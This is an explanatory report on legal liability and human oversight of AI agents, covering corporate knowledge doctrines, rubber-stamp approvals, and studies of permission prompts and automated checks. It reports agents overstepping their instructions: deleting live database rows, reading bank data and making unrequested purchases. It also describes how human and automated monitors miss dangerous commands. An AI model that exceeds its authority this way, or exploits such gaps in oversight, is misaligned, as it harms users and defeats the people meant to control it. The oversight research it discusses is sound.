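If the helmet importer were a small British company, its purchasing manager might well be a senior manager. But section 250 applies only if the manager "commits an offence", which includes having the state of mind that offence requires. A manager who honestly trusted a false certificate has not committed an offence of knowingly issuing one, so there is no offence to attribute to the company. The reform therefore does not help a prosecutor when the relevant fact was only in the software.

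### Offences that need no corporate knowledge

The UK has also created "failure to prevent" offences, which do not depend on what the company knew. They cover bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, for large organisations, fraud. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) treats them as part of the same expansion of corporate liability as section 250. Under the fraud offence, the company is guilty if an employee or another person acting for it commits a fraud intending to benefit the company or its clients, even if its directors were unaware of it. McDermott, another law firm, explains that the company has a full defence if it can prove that it had reasonable fraud prevention procedures at the time.

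This model suits AI drafting in one respect, because a court can examine a company's procedures more easily than its state of mind. But somebody must still have committed a fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. If an AI agent invents a test result and every employee believes it, there was no fraud for the company to prevent.

Parliament could fill the gap with an offence of failing to prevent false statements in automated certificates. Although this would criminalise what is essentially negligence, legislatures already do that where safety is at stake. A defence of reasonable procedures would protect companies that had checked their agents properly.

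### Should software count as part of the company's mind?

Several scholars would instead change what counts as the company's knowledge. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that without such a change, companies will become harder to punish as they replace employees with software. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) gives the example of a financial institution whose algorithm trades on inside information. The post argues that shielding companies from liability for such harms encourages them to rush out algorithms that need years of programming and testing.

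Diamantis's answer adapts the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. They argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so he believes what is written in it even before he looks. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes Diamantis's conclusion that the law must sometimes treat companies "as if they 'know' information stored on their servers". On this view, the importer knew about the postponed tests.

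The notebook example works because its owner wrote in it, consults it constantly and trusts it. A company's servers also hold spam, abandoned drafts and reports that contradict each other, and treating all of it as known would be absurd. It might also encourage companies to delete records. Diamantis says only that the law must "sometimes" treat stored information as known, so the proposal depends on which information counts. One sensible option would be to count only information that the agent retrieved for the task. The importer would then be treated as knowing about the email that its agent opened while preparing the certificate, but not every email in the archive.

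Attributing knowledge to a company doesn't settle who acted. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) points out that liability requires a harmful act and that "Only people act". Diamantis has since proposed treating an algorithm as an employee if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefit from it, so that ordinary attribution rules would apply. Courts could use this test easily, but an offence of knowledge would still require the algorithm to know something, and the proposal doesn't explain what that means. When an employee signs an AI's draft, a person has acted, so only the knowledge is missing.

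The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant looks for a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices, an approach she calls systems intentionality. In a case the High Court of Australia decided in 2024, a training college that enrolled students through recruiters had removed two safeguards: a phone call to check that new students were suitable, and a process for withdrawing inactive students before they incurred debts. Many more students then ended up with debts for courses they never started. Under Bant's approach, a court can infer what the college was willing to let happen from the system it chose, without finding a director who said so.

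A company's systems are better evidence of its general attitude than of its knowledge of a particular fact. An importer that tells its agent to leave out anything that might delay a certificate has shown that it does not much care whether certificates are true, but not that it knew about this year's helmets. Companies also buy agents with settings that nobody there has considered, and those settings are little evidence of what the company intended.

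Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine the AI itself, without making it a legal person. They treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. They use a graph to trace how the developer, the company and the user each contributed to the harm. In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it creates other AIs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was lawful, so Mukherjee and Chang want the court to look at who designed the system to pursue its goal that way and who could have restricted it.

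Such a graph would help a judge identify the people whose choices mattered. The stand-ins for mental states are less convincing. Nearly every agent pursues goals, so the pursuit of a goal alone cannot distinguish a harmful intention from a harmless one. The agent's safety features may also be better evidence about its developer than about the importer, which probably cannot inspect them.

### Perrier's knowledge score

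Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it can establish a fact. Each way of finding out gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = [1 ÷ (1 + *T*/*R*)] × (1 − *E*)

Here *T* is the expected time that the search takes, *R* is a reference time suited to the context, and *E* is the total error rate. The total combines the chance of a retrieval error, the chance that the AI misstates what it found and the chance that the final verification goes wrong:

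*E* = 1 − (1 − retrieval error)(1 − generation error)(1 − verification error)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

Suppose the importer can search its laboratory emails in 6 seconds and the reference time is 60 seconds. The speed factor is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.909. With a retrieval error of 2%, a verification error of 3% and no generated text, the total error is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%. The score is 0.909 × 0.9506, or about 0.86. If an employee needed two hours to search the files by hand, the speed factor would be 1 ÷ 121, and the score would be below 0.01 even if the employee never made a mistake.

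Perrier maps the score onto existing legal standards. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough search, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but didn't. The score is most useful for constructive knowledge, since an importer that could have found the laboratory's email in six seconds has little excuse for missing it.

The formula gives strange results as a measure of actual knowledge. An employee who finds the email after a two-hour search plainly knows about it, yet the score is almost zero. The same problem appears in Perrier's own simulation, which compared two imaginary companies searching 62 documents and set the threshold for knowledge at 0.7. In one task, the company with the older system found everything it needed without error in 5.9 seconds but scored only 0.63. The company with the newer system took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. Only the second company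 counted as knowing the fact, because its search was about four seconds faster.

Those scores imply a reference time of ten seconds, and they depend heavily on that choice. The table shows new scores for the importer's two searches, with a reference time of one eight-hour working day.

| Search | Score if *R* = 60 seconds | Score if *R* = 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| six-second automated check, 4.94% error | 0.86 | 0.95 |
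| two-hour manual search, no errors | 0.008 | 0.80 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the manual search fails in one column and passes in the other. The formula does not determine the right reference time or threshold, so a judge would have to decide what was reasonable before using it, even though the score was supposed to help decide that.

The error calculation also assumes that errors in the search and the verification are independent, but a misleading subject line could cause errors in both. Perrier recognises this and recommends measuring the joint error rate in such cases.

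A more basic problem is that the score measures how good a search is, not what it finds. In one of Perrier's examples, a reliable monitoring system finds that a medical device fails 0.1% of the time, twice the permitted rate. Perrier says the statement that the device is safe therefore gets a low score, which shows that the statement is false. But under the formula, a fast and accurate system should score highly whatever it finds. The company knows the device is unsafe because it read the measured failure rate, not because of the score.

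Perrier also suggests that failing to use an easy, reliable check can be evidence of wilful blindness. That holds only if there is also evidence that someone suspected the truth, and the score does not measure suspicion.

### Who answers within the company?

When a company is liable, its employees may also be held responsible for what they did. The person who signed is the easiest to identify. But a company can be convicted even if the employees who handled the transactions are acquitted, as the bank's head tellers were.

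A more senior officer may be guilty under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which does not require a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, worked in Philadelphia and had delegated sanitation to others. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An officer can argue in defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

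A food executive who delegates labelling to an AI agent is in much the same position as Park. The executive could have required someone to check the labels, so "the agent did it" would be a weak defence. Courts apply this doctrine mainly to food, drugs and some other public-welfare laws. It would not override the helmet statute's requirement that a criminal violation be knowing and wilful.

Directors owe the company a different duty. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), comes from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. The judge approved a modest settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to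 them. Later decisions made clear that directors are liable only if they made no real effort to set up such a system or consciously ignored problems reported through it. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

Shareholders seldom win these cases, but they have a better chance when the board neglected a risk central to the business. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, which sold little besides ice cream. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the company's directors to proceed because they allegedly had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. A helmet importer's directors would be exposed to a similar claim if they made an AI agent responsible for safety certificates and had no way to learn of its mistakes.

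Perrier argues that a board has a weaker defense if a search taking milliseconds would have revealed what it did not know. That is true of an ordinary claim for carelessness, but *Caremark* requires bad faith, and failing to run a search is not bad faith by itself. Petrin (2026) notes that harm to outsiders can nonetheless lead to claims against directors and officers. Any damages in a shareholder claim of this kind go to the company, so an injured cyclist would have to sue separately.

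### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human takes the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

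One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them. An approver who relies on an agent's summary can be misled in a similar way if the agent leaves out a crucial email.

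Mukherjee and Chang make the same point about a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona involving a self-driving Uber. Prosecutors charged the car's backup driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that her distraction was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each test car and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

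The reply to Elish is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault, as the Uber driver was. If approvers could always blame the system, they would have less reason to read what they sign, and a company could leave everyone's responsibility vague. A named signer can also refuse to sign, and that refusal may be the last chance to stop a false certificate.

This is a good argument for holding signers responsible for what they could reasonably have done, but not for excusing the company. The law can punish both, and in the robo-signing settlement the mortgage companies bore most of the cost. Responsibility should depend largely on who could have prevented the error. The helmet manager could have opened the attached test report, and deserves some blame for not doing so. But other people decided what the agent would put in its summaries and allowed only ten minutes for three items. If only the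 manager is punished, they have little reason to change those decisions.

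## When does the law disregard a human approval as a formality?

The law disregards an approval when a rule requires a person to make a decision and the approver only passed on the software's decision. Contract law, by contrast, usually enforces a signature on an unread document because it protects the other party. A supplier needs to rely on a signed contract, however carefully the signer considered it. Rules that require a human decision protect the person affected by the decision. Someone rejected by an insurer or employer wants a person to have considered their case, and a signature doesn't show that anyone did.

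Most of these rules cover decisions about individuals, so they would not apply to the helmet importer's supply contract, certificate or payment, but they could apply to its hiring. Suppose the importer needs staff for new warehouses in Rotterdam and Leeds. An agent scores 400 applicants and proposes rejecting 350 of them, and a hiring manager clicks "approve".

### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If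 the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a single click does not take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise, the importer could avoid the rule by paying someone to click. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a summary by the Spanish regulator AEPD, explains that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) likewise told organisations that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

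The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If producing the score did not count as a decision, the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the bank would be unable to explain the score.

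Legiscope, which sells compliance software, cautions that the judgment applies Article 22 only to scores that play a determining role in someone else's decision. The warehouse applicants' scores could still qualify. If an outside vendor runs the scoring agent and the manager rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor may itself be making automated decisions, even if the manager approves each rejection.

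### Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of the accounts of drivers whom its systems had linked to fraud. Uber said that its Risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated every signal of possible fraud by hand. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeals court did not. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

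The court also had no examples or figures for what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. If Uber had shown that its staff reinstated, say, one blocked driver in five, it would have been hard to call their review symbolic. The court expected Uber to prove that the review was real, because the drivers could not see what happened in Kraków.

On the same day, the court ruled on a similar request from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, they wanted information about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. The Uber and Ola rulings also treated allocating rides, setting prices and rating drivers as automated decisions. Article 22 can therefore cover small decisions that a company makes thousands of times a day and would not think to send to a person.

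Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Article 22 decisions also led to a much larger fine on Uber, of €825 million, which Rijo (2026) discusses in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

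The UK has now put the regulators' idea into legislation. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person from their data.

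The Act does not define "meaningful". Ministers can specify which cases count through regulations approved by Parliament, so a future government could accept fairly limited review. The Act already sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a "reject" button might be enough to avoid that classification even if nobody ever pressed it.

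The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers the ICO contacted thought they passed, because their hiring managers looked at the scores from their recruitment tools and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

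In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The same manager can therefore make real decisions about some candidates and rubber-stamp others. The importer's manager may have studied the 50 applicants who got through, but that would not count as human review of the 350 who did not. The experts' careful configuration of the tool does not count either, because they did it long before anyone applied.

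Failing the UK test does not usually make a decision unlawful. An employer can automate the rejections if it tells applicants, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Employers therefore have less reason to stage a review. One that cannot read all 350 applications can say so and review those of the applicants who object, although many rejected applicants will not object. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

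The ICO has not finalised its guidance on automated decision-making. It published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming" in mid-November. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the draft requires reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.

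### California's human-involvement test

California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test. Its rules give people new rights to notice and information when a business makes significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, using technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A business avoids these duties if a human is sufficiently involved. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

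The regulator's board approved the rules in July 2025, effective January 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

The requirement to weigh other information is the most demanding. A manager who sees only the agent's score and written explanation has nothing to weigh them against. To meet this requirement, the importer would have to give the manager the applications, or other information that did not come from the agent, and the manager would have to use it.

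### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR, UK and California tests depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to make human oversight possible before they put a system into use. This requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It would normally cover an agent that scores job applicants but not one that drafts supply contracts.

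Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
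- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual for a statute in naming a psychological weakness, automation bias, in the people it relies on. But it only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of that bias, and it does not require evidence that awareness reduces it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

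Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Neither article specifies how long a review should take, although "support" could reasonably include enough time.

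These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

The importer cannot use the delay, or the division of duties between provider and deployer, as an excuse under the GDPR. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) points out that Article 22 does not follow that division. Responsibility under Article 22 depends on who made the decision about the person, and that can be a company that bought its agent from someone else.

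### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known US dispute about nominal approval involves doctors at the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into the company's claims-review process, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), which flags claims where the patient's diagnosis is not one that Cigna's policies accept for the treatment. Patients then sued. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats ProPublica's figures, alleging that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims without opening patient files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

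Cigna disputes this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second claim "inaccurate" and says the process was meant to speed up the approval of covered treatments. It says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing off on a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It had earlier told a trade publication that the process could not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports, but a patient can still be left with the bill.

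In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed only part of the patients' case against Cigna. The patients said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make the denials. Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only licensed physicians and other competent health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

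At this stage, Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was right. He also dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. A company can use a defective process to reach a decision it was entitled to make. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the process on their claims, and they had none to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving an algorithm's involvement can be difficult.

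Even if the average is right, it does not show what the doctors did. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 claims would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. In that time, the doctor could check that Cigna's policy excluded a particular test for a particular diagnosis, which would have some value if all 500 claims depended on that question. The check would not reveal that one patient had another condition that justified the test, because that condition would be recorded in the patient's file. Whether batch approval is a real decision therefore depends on whether the rule requires a judgement about the policy or about each patient.

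The case is still going. In August 2026, the two sides proposed a timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask by 29 October to sue on behalf of a wider class, and written arguments on that request would continue until 15 March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

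### What the tests have in common

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report, says that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". The laws and rulings above use different words, but the same five factors recur. The table shows how far a log of the approval process could prove each one.

| Factor | Where it appears | What a log can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Time | the Cigna ruling; the ICO also requires review before the decision takes effect | when the approver opened and approved the item, but not whether they were paying attention |
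| Competence | EU guidelines, ICO, California, AI Act | almost nothing, although training records and test results can help |
| Information | EU guidelines; California requires information besides the output | what was on the screen and which files the approver opened, but not what they understood |
| Authority to refuse | all the regulators' tests and the AI Act | that the software allowed a refusal, but not whether a manager would have punished one |
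| Actual refusals | the Amsterdam ruling on Uber | how many there were and what happened next, but not whether they were right |

A log is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. If it shows that a manager approved 350 rejections in 40 seconds, nobody will believe that the manager considered each applicant. But a record of two minutes on each does not prove that the manager was reading. Logs can also help the other side. ProPublica, for example, based its Cigna figures on company documents.

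Refusals are probably the most informative entry, but they are hard to interpret without the agent's error rate. A manager who never overturns a rejection may be rubber-stamping, or the agent may be very accurate. Suppose separate checks show that 3% of the agent's proposed rejections are wrong, and a manager has approved 1,000 of them without changing one. A manager who caught one wrong rejection in ten would overturn about three on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of overturning none would be about 5%. The record would therefore be strong evidence that the review was not working, even if the manager had opened every file.

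Counting refusals can mislead a court if managers know refusals are being counted. A company that wants its review to look real could tell them to overturn a few decisions each week, so the court should also look at why they overturned those decisions.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, as the policies require. Green also argued that, by assuming people can do this, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer objections by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, who then takes the blame for errors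 they had little chance of preventing.

Green's second criticism applies even when everyone acts in good faith. A recruitment vendor may believe hiring managers will catch its tool's mistakes, and the managers may believe the vendor has already dealt with them.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share some of these doubts in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), but they also partly answer them. They argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. Besides catching errors, a person can slow a process down, explain a decision to someone it has hurt, or treat them with more dignity than a machine would. A hiring manager who is bad at spotting wrong scores may still be good at listening to a rejected applicant.

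Courts also do not have to accept a human's presence as proof of meaningful involvement. When Uber pointed to its team in Kraków, the Amsterdam court asked what the team had actually done. Removing the requirement for meaningful involvement would have left the drivers with less protection, unless lawmakers had replaced it with something better.

This reply works well for Article 22, at least when someone has the money and patience to sue, but less well for the AI Act. Under Articles 14 and 26, the importer could buy a tool with an override button, train its managers and give them authority to use the button, without measuring whether they catch the tool's errors. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could then review both. Requiring this for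 every office tool would be slow and expensive, but it is reasonable for a system that decides who gets a job or a medical payment. Sometimes the evidence would show that no reviewer could do the task in the time available, and the agency would have to find a safer system or leave the decision to people.

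## How often do people stop a harmful agent action when asked to approve it?

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command when a permission prompt asked them to allow it. In smaller experiments, where harmful requests were more frequent and the approvers' only job was to review requests, they stopped between 45% and 76% of the harmful ones. None of these experiments put the approvers' own files or money at risk, so the rate in real work could differ.

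Green wants agencies to produce figures like these before they rely on human oversight. Most of these figures date from August 2026 or later, and the largest set comes from a company that sells an agent.

### Anthropic's permission-prompt study

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default for individual and small-team customers, replacing most of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind that decision.

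The company hired the testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. The automated check, which reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Claude Code's real users refuse about 3% of all prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. So after 50 prompts, the testers may have been hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous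 command than an ordinary one.

Some of that fall may not be due to tiredness, because testers who get through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift among people who repeatedly review AI agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of these changes.

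Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether a few people catch such commands reliably or everyone catches them occasionally. If about one person in seven catches nearly everything, a company should choose those people as approvers, but if everyone's attention comes and goes, it would do better to send people fewer prompts.

### What the human adds to the automated check

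Anthropic reports that testers refused only 6 commands that the software check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that a tester approved. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), and 110 got past both. The check alone stopped 89.0%. The testers caught one more command for every 175 sessions, in a study where every session contained a dangerous command.

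The testers also added less to the check than their overall record would suggest. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed. If their catches had been independent of the check's, they would have refused 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a human a poor backup. However, Anthropic describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous", and a person might add more when the danger depends on information unavailable to the software, such as what a supplier said on the phone.

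### Approvals in real use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,990, or 99.9%. Users who approved 97% would refuse 300 prompts, but at the testers' catch rate, only one or two of those would be dangerous.

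People object much more often when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They probably reject many of these because they prefer a different approach rather than because they fear harm, but the rejections show that they read the plan. *SWE-chat* (2026) found a similar pattern in recorded sessions with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its response after roughly 46% of their requests.

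Reviewing plans may prevent some harmful actions without making people better at stopping the rest. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but those methods gave people less of an advantage in stopping such an action once it was visible.

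Anthropic also looked for actual damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

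This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. Many people who nominally approve commands by hand have also turned off some of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that users were never asked to approve.

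Developers' accounts of their own care are more favorable than the test results, though still not very reassuring. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Either people overrate their own care or careful reading often fails to reveal the danger.

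Careful review of an agent's code does not seem to carry over to approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

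### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had little reason to protect a computer that wasn't theirs. Some may have recognised the command as destructive but decided that it could do no harm in a test environment. That would fit the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment. Developers whose own files were at stake might well do better than 13.6%.

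Other features of the study probably made the testers seem better at catching harmful actions than they would be in everyday use. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous to anyone who read and understood them. A payment to a plausible but wrong account would be harder to spot.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because fewer prompts make its product more convenient. The company reports that teams using the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. This interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation requests do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He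 also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that the check defeats attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

The 89% may also somewhat overstate how well the software works. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company wrote then that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sound for people who review carefully, but few of the testers seem to have done so.

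### Yan's simulated day

Most people who approve agents' actions will not be programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of errands. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

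Yan compared three arrangements:

- Per-action approval (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review (44 people): a language model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant.
- User-written rules (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

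People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, and those with automated review blocked 53.9%. People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the per-action group's and 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

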